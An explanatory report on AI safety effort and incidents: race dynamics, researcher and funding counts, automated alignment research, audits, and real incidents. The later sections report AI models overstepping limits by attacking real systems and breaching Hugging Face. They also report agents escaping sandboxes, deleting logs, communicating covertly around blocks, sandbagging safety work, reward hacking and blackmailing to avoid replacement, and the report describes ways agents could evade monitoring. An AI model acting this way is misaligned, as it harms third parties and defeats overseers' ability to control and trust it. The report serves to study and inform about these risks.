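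The idea of a safety budget works badly when a company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because it will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. It could then pass over a cheap and effective technique for one that is easier to explain or check. Redwood Research also points out that a more powerful developer can afford a larger safety budget, which is one argument for careful companies to stay at the frontier. The effect is weaker than it seems, because advances soon spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

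### Slowing down alone or together

Whether developers could agree to accept the remaining disadvantages of safety depends partly on their incentives. Commentators often describe the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.

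In his example, two countries could build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose that surviving is worth 1 in a world your country leads, 0.5 in a world the other leads, and 0.75 in a shared one. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives 0.5 for rushing alone (0.5 × 1), 0.2 for letting the other country rush alone (0.4 × 0.5), and 0.675 for going slowly together (0.9 × 0.75). Your country therefore does better to go slowly if the other does, but to rush if the other rushes, since yours might finish first.

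The result depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk. If both countries went slowly and the chance of extinction were still 40%, going slowly together would be worth only 0.45, and rushing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. With these values, that happens once the chance of extinction exceeds one third. Alignment research therefore affects whether an agreement is possible, because countries have little reason to wait if nobody can use the time to reduce the risk.

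Whether developers rush also depends on what each side believes. As Carlsmith notes, a country or company that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway and won't want an agreement. A developer that assumes its rivals will never hold back may rush for that reason, which would confirm its rivals' suspicions.

A single developer can still "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also stop competing and do safety research for everyone, though the companies that keep competing will continue to create the risk.

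*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the risk of catastrophe changes when AI companies slow down together rather than alone. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only partway, and most of the benefit is lost. If the companies keep racing but must each devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, a larger share than OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

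The size of these effects depends on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model can't measure how dangerous the real race is. It is more useful for showing that safety spending and speed are separate, so a rule about one needn't change the other.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia agreed to a safety pact with the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, the audits could lower the risk somewhat but wouldn't slow the race.

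Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Some outsiders doubt that the companies are sincere. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think an earlier proposal by Anthropic was "a genuine call to slow down", and he saw no chance of a slowdown.

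Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country, because governments routinely make competitors follow common rules. Voluntary policies can become the basis for such regulation. Company frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A law that requires the same safeguards from competitors removes much of the disadvantage of adopting them, at least among the companies it covers.

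Restraint is much harder between countries. Governments can track advanced chips because they come from a specific supply chain, but they can't easily check whether researchers elsewhere are finding better algorithms, which would make any hidden chips more powerful. An agreement could also concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or help authoritarian governments gain an advantage. Even if everyone cooperates, people will die during a delay from causes that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts ordinary deaths at about 0.75% of the population a year and the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks alignment research could achieve for at least a few years.

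## Counting the effort: researchers, money, papers and AI systems that do research

In 2022, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as making models resist attacks. By September 2025, there were about 600. The number of people in non-technical safety, mostly policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500.

These figures are totals of the estimated staff at known safety organisations, about 70 of which are technical. The person who compiled them found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. The totals leave out academics who study safety outside recognised safety groups, engineers who spend only part of their time on it, and many Chinese institutes. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed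 with 10 staff, but one of its researchers put the number at 18. A few entries are probably too high, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety.

One critic noticed that the newest version had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher. That inference is weak, because part of the increase came from a change of method. The newest version uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it was founded, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This also makes the field's estimated growth rate of 21% a year too low.

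The count is most uncertain for the AI companies. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, or 85 in all. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* is an anonymous summary of *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson. According to the summary, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

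Most of the gap between 85 and 373 probably comes from what counts as safety work. The figure of 85 covers teams doing technical research, while 373 may include people who write policies or handle abuse by users. Using 373 for the companies would bring the technical total for 2025 to about 900.

The field has probably grown since then. Organizers of AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000–2,500 people to complete them in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count. Most graduates will need jobs and experienced supervisors before they add much to the research, and some will complete more than one fellowship.

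### Money and computing power

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main charitable funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
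| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The totals are about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but the real increase is probably less than threefold. The totals count some money twice because funders on the list also give to each other. Several figures for 2026 are targets, and Longview's comes from hiring material it has since taken down. Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. Its public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026 by mid-October, although they leave out some very large grants, including one of $160 million.

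Even so, funding has grown faster than the number of researchers did up to 2025, but it doesn't reach everyone who could use it. Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme, had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money went to 33.

Spending on capability is much larger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone spent about $90 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres. Much of that equipment serves customers instead of developing new models, so the whole sum isn't a fair comparison. But a tenth of it would still be nearly five times what all the charitable funders hoped to give in 2026. The charitable total doesn't include what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

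Computing power allows a closer comparison, because the same chips can run either kind of research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research and development carried out by AI systems used about 12%. That week may not be typical, since a single large training run could change the percentages a great deal. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

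Anthropic tracks computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The 6% is close to the 5% assumed in Gan's race model for companies racing without a rule on safety spending. It is well below the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, though that promise wasn't limited to research compute.

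A small share of a frontier developer's computing power can still be a lot. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If a company's research compute doubles and the share for safety stays at 6%, its safety researchers can run twice as many experiments.

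A company that wants to give safety more compute than this has to take it from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from capability research and from customers. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models and lengthens the time spent at each level of danger. Cutting customers' share doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

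In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point for the same loss of service to customers. As in Gan's race model, the starting probabilities are assumptions. The comparison suggests that a company could do a lot more safety research without slowing its capability research, but that most of the risk would remain.

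### Papers

Safety research made up 0.3% of the papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences had taken place. These shares come from a language model that classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 as safety research, 999 of them from 2026.

A broader count gives a lower share. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO defined safety very loosely, which raises the share, but it compared safety articles with AI research of every kind, including work that would never appear at a leading conference. Its data end before most of the conference growth. In newer ETO figures, Chinese organisations' yearly output of safety articles grew by 365% between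 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones, so the headcount's omission of Chinese institutes is a serious gap.

A count of safety organisations' staff would also miss researchers elsewhere, who have evidently produced most of the growth in safety papers at conferences. Of the 954 such papers from 2026 with full texts available, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder, though some links escaped detection.

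The papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Since 2019 there have been 657 on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and 457 on alignment training. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine were about control, which means safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to get around them. Researchers often publish work on these newer topics as reports or blog posts, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

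*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure the companies' own output by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. This is weak evidence of a change in effort, because a short product announcement counts as much as a year-long research project, and Anthropic's share may have fallen because it had more products to announce.

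### Effort and pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long skilled people need for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

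At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three years, which is how long the number of technical safety researchers took to double. A study of one generation of models can therefore go out of date quickly. But the comparison doesn't show that the field is falling behind by any particular amount, because a model that can work twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard to align.

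METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI systems' contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

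Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. So outsiders can't check the estimate properly, and METR itself thinks much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. But if the estimate is roughly right, a year-long safety project now has to keep up with about twice as much change in the models as before.

These ratios can't settle whether alignment research is adequate, even in the limited sense of having enough people and money, because that depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. A few thousand researchers could be plenty if the problem is like working out the law of gravitation, which Newton did more or less alone, but far too few if it is like the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people.

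Shares can also change for irrelevant reasons. If OpenAI doubled its workforce by hiring salespeople, its safety share would halve even if it kept every safety researcher. Adding people also doesn't speed up every kind of work, since nobody can test safeguards on a model before it exists. The counts are better evidence that particular problems are neglected. Conferences published nine papers on control in eight years, so an extra researcher in that area has a good chance of finding something useful that nobody has tried.

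### Safety research that is really capability research

Anyone who uses these counts to measure safety effort also assumes that work called "safety" makes models safer in ways that ordinary progress wouldn't. RLHF gives reason to doubt this. As it became a standard way of making products, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of them as safety research would make the field look very large.

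Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They took dozens of models and their scores on common tests of ability, and gave each model a single capability score of the form

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where each z is the model's result on one test, measured as a distance from the average, and each w is the weight given to that test. A standard method called principal component analysis chose the weights so that the sum captured as much of the difference between models as possible. It captured about three quarters, which means that models good at one test were usually good at the others. Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the capability score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

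Scores on TruthfulQA and on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, each had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with capability, so a model's capability predicted fairly well how "safe" it would look on these tests. Scores on tests of social bias were much less correlated with capability. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous. The results also depended on the choice of measure. Calibration error had little correlation with capability, but the Brier score, which measures calibration and accuracy together, was closely correlated with it.

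Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in ability as gains in safety, and they recommend that researchers work on problems that don't get solved automatically as models become more capable. This is good advice for choosing projects. If models become more truthful as they become more capable, the improvement is real, but it may not require safety researchers.

However, a high correlation across different models doesn't show that a particular piece of safety research only improved ability, because the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe. A controlled experiment is a better test. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ordinary safety training, it became much safer while its MMLU score fell slightly, so that gain in safety can't have been a gain in general ability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark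 valuable either, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

The objection applies to some kinds of research much more than others. Alignment training accounts for about a fifth of the conference safety papers, so even if all of it were really capability research, most of the papers would remain. The objection matters more for computing power, because a company under a rule that limited capability research would have a reason to relabel it as safety research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) accepts that the boundary is fuzzy and proposes counting doubtful work as capability research. By that standard, a developer's safety share would probably be lower than its own estimate. The overlap also matters in Gan's model, where fixing safety's share of compute in advance has little downside unless the safety research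 also advances capability.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems could soon matter more than the number of human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and several experiments have tested whether alignment research can be handed over too.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes research that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings in a common forum. After a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the target. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

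The two human researchers would have spent about 80 hours if they worked ordinary weeks, a tenth of the agents' total. But the agents cost less than $23 an hour, much less than experienced researchers, and a company can run hundreds of them at once. The experiment is good evidence that AI labour can make rapid progress on a well-defined safety problem.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems. AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This makes it less likely that the April result depended on one convenient problem. But the agents worked on failures that people had already identified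 and found ways to measure, and their methods may not work on frontier models.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems like these "number-go-up tasks", because anyone can check progress by looking at a score. They are easy to hand over because the person in charge doesn't need to trust the agent's opinion of its own work. If only 5 in 100 ideas are any good, the agents can try all 100 and keep the five that raise the score. Developers can also use the score as a reward in training, as they do with mathematics and programming, so models are likely to keep getting better at such tasks.

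People still have to choose what the score measures and notice when a good score is misleading. Agents told to improve a model's score on harmful requests could succeed by making it refuse far too many requests, as happened by accident with one version of SAVeR². The more methods the agents try, the more likely they are to find one that exploits a flaw in the test.

### Why research judgement is harder to hand over

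*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge safety research before anyone has carried it out. It asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two scored near chance and one below it. The test is too small to show that newer models are worse judges, but it gives no sign that their rapid progress at programming has made them better.

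The humans' 77% is also far from perfect, so part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what good research looks like. This makes judgement hard to train as well as to test. A developer can reward a model for agreeing with experts, but that teaches it to copy their opinions, including any mistakes they share. Finding out whether a proposal was good may take years and a lot of computing power, and some questions, such as whether a safeguard will work on much more capable models, can't be answered until those models exist.

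METR found a similar weakness with different tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automated researchers would need to design good tests before they could work on a failure that nobody has measured yet.

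In a more encouraging result, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step within a project is a narrower task than choosing the project, and the model has much more information about what has already failed. Models may therefore learn to manage experiments before they can tell which ones are worth doing.

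Even fairly good judgement doesn't replace a reliable test. Suppose again that 5 in 100 ideas are good, and that a judge classifies each idea correctly 60% of the time. The judge approves three of the good ideas and 38 of the bad ones, so only about 7% of the approved ideas are good. A judge who is right 77% of the time raises this to 15%. (Choosing between two proposals isn't the same as approving them one by one, so these percentages are only an illustration.)

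Poor judgement could also be deliberate. OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose in safety research tasks, and frmsaul cites the incident as a reason to build a large public benchmark for such research. A benchmark could show that a model was doing worse at safety research than at comparable capability research. It would help much less with tasks like judging proposals, where experts disagree and a deliberately bad answer looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

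If safety research depends more on judgement than capability research does, AI labour could widen the gap between them. Suppose 50% of safety research and 80% of capability research consists of checkable tasks, and AI makes those tasks ten times faster. Safety research would then take 55% of its original time (0.5 + 0.05), making it 1.8 times as fast, while capability research would take 28% (0.2 + 0.08), making it 3.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured the real proportions, and capability research needs judgement too. A developer could compensate by giving safety research more of its AI labour, but in July 2026 Anthropic was using twice as much of its research compute for AI-driven research and development as for all safety work.

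## Audits and incidents: how well current models are aligned and watched

Finding out whether current models behave well requires examining the models and the systems that AI companies use to watch them, not just headcounts and budgets. Outside auditors do some of this work, and incidents provide unplanned evidence.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The previous rating was "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

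Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little damage, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. If a model did have such hidden misalignment in everything it does, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. So the low rating depends mostly on the models being weak or well aligned.

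Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

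The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating itself, because it affects whether the risk will stay low. A model that can't carry out a long, hidden plan is safe whatever it is trying to do, but only until a more capable model replaces it. That may not take long, since METR finds that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every few months. If good alignment were the main reason for the low risk, there would be more hope of it staying low.

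A year earlier, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to sabotage anything important, and agreed that the risk was low. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model wasn't very capable. Models have improved enormously since then, but METR's confidence still doesn't rest mainly on their alignment.

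METR's reviews of a different risk, that models might take over research and development, follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

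By November the conclusion itself was less certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

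### What auditors can see

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but did not alter its conclusions. After seeing examples in the internal version that the public version left out, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

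A review like this can find gaps in a company's argument, but it can't find problems that the company left out or doesn't know about. Better access helps reveal problems the company left out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

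Giving an outside evaluator access doesn't let everyone else check the evidence, because the company can still redact it, as Anthropic did in METR's November assessment. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditing is premature in some ways, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. AI auditors have to rely largely on judgement, whereas financial auditors can check accounts against established rules. If the evidence is also secret, other researchers can't check that judgement or use it to develop better standards. This seems right, but it is a stronger argument for publishing more evidence than for having fewer audits.

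Testing a safeguard gives better evidence than reading about it. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally as of 21 July. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI didn't monitor its reinforcement learning runs.

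OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This closes an obvious gap in coverage but doesn't show how often the monitoring catches a misbehaving model, which is probably a harder question.

Most developers have had much less outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No Chinese developer took part.

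### Claude on real computer systems

The most serious incidents at Anthropic came from cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

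According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 used this access to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it to attack a real company's website in four runs. The models had no cyber safeguards, which is normal for such tests because safeguards would hide what the models can do.

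The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January but went undetected until August. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for its July disclosure but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It noticed them while assembling transcripts for METR.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) helps explain the delay. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person.

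After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts means very little, because in most of them Claude had no opportunity to attack a real system. A useful denominator would count only the runs in which it could have.

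The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, challenged Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

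That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate for this challenge could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The behaviour wasn't a one-off under these conditions, but the rate is a poor guide to what happens with ordinary customers, who don't ask for help with a hacking contest and can't switch off the safeguards.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

Anthropic has changed how it describes the incidents. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company later retreated from this explanation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

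In its August account, Anthropic blames both its security and its models. One of the models' faults was motivated reasoning. When Claude saw signs that it was on the real internet, it may have interpreted them in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve the task. Anthropic also thinks the tests contributed, because the instructions were false and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

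This is more convincing than the letter. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it carried on after seeing evidence that they were real. How bad the behaviour was depends partly on how much the models understood, which was still unclear when Anthropic wrote the account.

To test a possible cause, Anthropic also trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which models could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

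Because the company tested the model before and after, this is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much wider misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much cheating in training contributed to the real incidents, since ordinary training has a far smaller share of environments that reward cheating. Anthropic doesn't think it was the only cause.

The problems with the environments are also some of the most direct evidence that safety work can fall behind. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

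The time and work spent on repairs count toward the development tax. Besides the freeze, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February after the model began gaming its rewards. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

### Smaller incidents on public websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world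 impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used a form to send Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

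So a model doesn't have to be especially capable to cause this sort of trouble if it has a task, access to a live website and nobody watching. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents the harm but doesn't change the model's tendency to cause it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

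In the largest known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that the agents had first hacked OpenAI's own systems to cheat on tests or get more internet access. Some tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

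According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began sending one another unexpected messages in May, well before the attack, through a shared store of software called Artifactory. OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and stopped the agents from posting them, Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents found another way to communicate. A few days later, they used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to escape their test environment.

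Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users. Dubach notes that this doesn't prove the agents touched nothing else.

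OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI also took about two months to notice the messages.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had limitations. Their 91-page analysis is an independent account of the attack, but it doesn't cover the weeks in May and June, when better monitoring could have prevented it. For those weeks, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report.

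The incident shows that current agents can cooperate over several days to do something harmful that no person asked for, and can get around an attempt to stop them. We can't infer from it how often this happens. The 700 agents shouldn't be counted as 700 separate failures, because they were reading each other's messages and a few of them may have influenced the rest to misbehave.

### Is misbehaviour becoming less common?

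Companies repeat some tests on each new model, which shows how behaviour changes from one model to the next. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios in one simulated company, as The Jerusalem Post reported. The scenarios threatened the model with replacement or gave it conflicting goals. Anthropic has since said newer models no longer do this, and blames the original behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). This explanation fits *Alignment Pretraining*, in which removing most discussion of AI from the training text made misaligned choices less common.

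Newer models also do better on tests of reckless behaviour. In one, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview, according to the notes on Anthropic's results in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. In a harder test, where the model has to continue a response that has already been started, Mythos Preview did something destructive in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview and found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 100 of every million responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than two.

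These are large improvements, but developers know the old tests well and can train against the behaviour they measure. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes four newer failures that the old blackmail scenarios wouldn't have revealed: agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person standing in for them.

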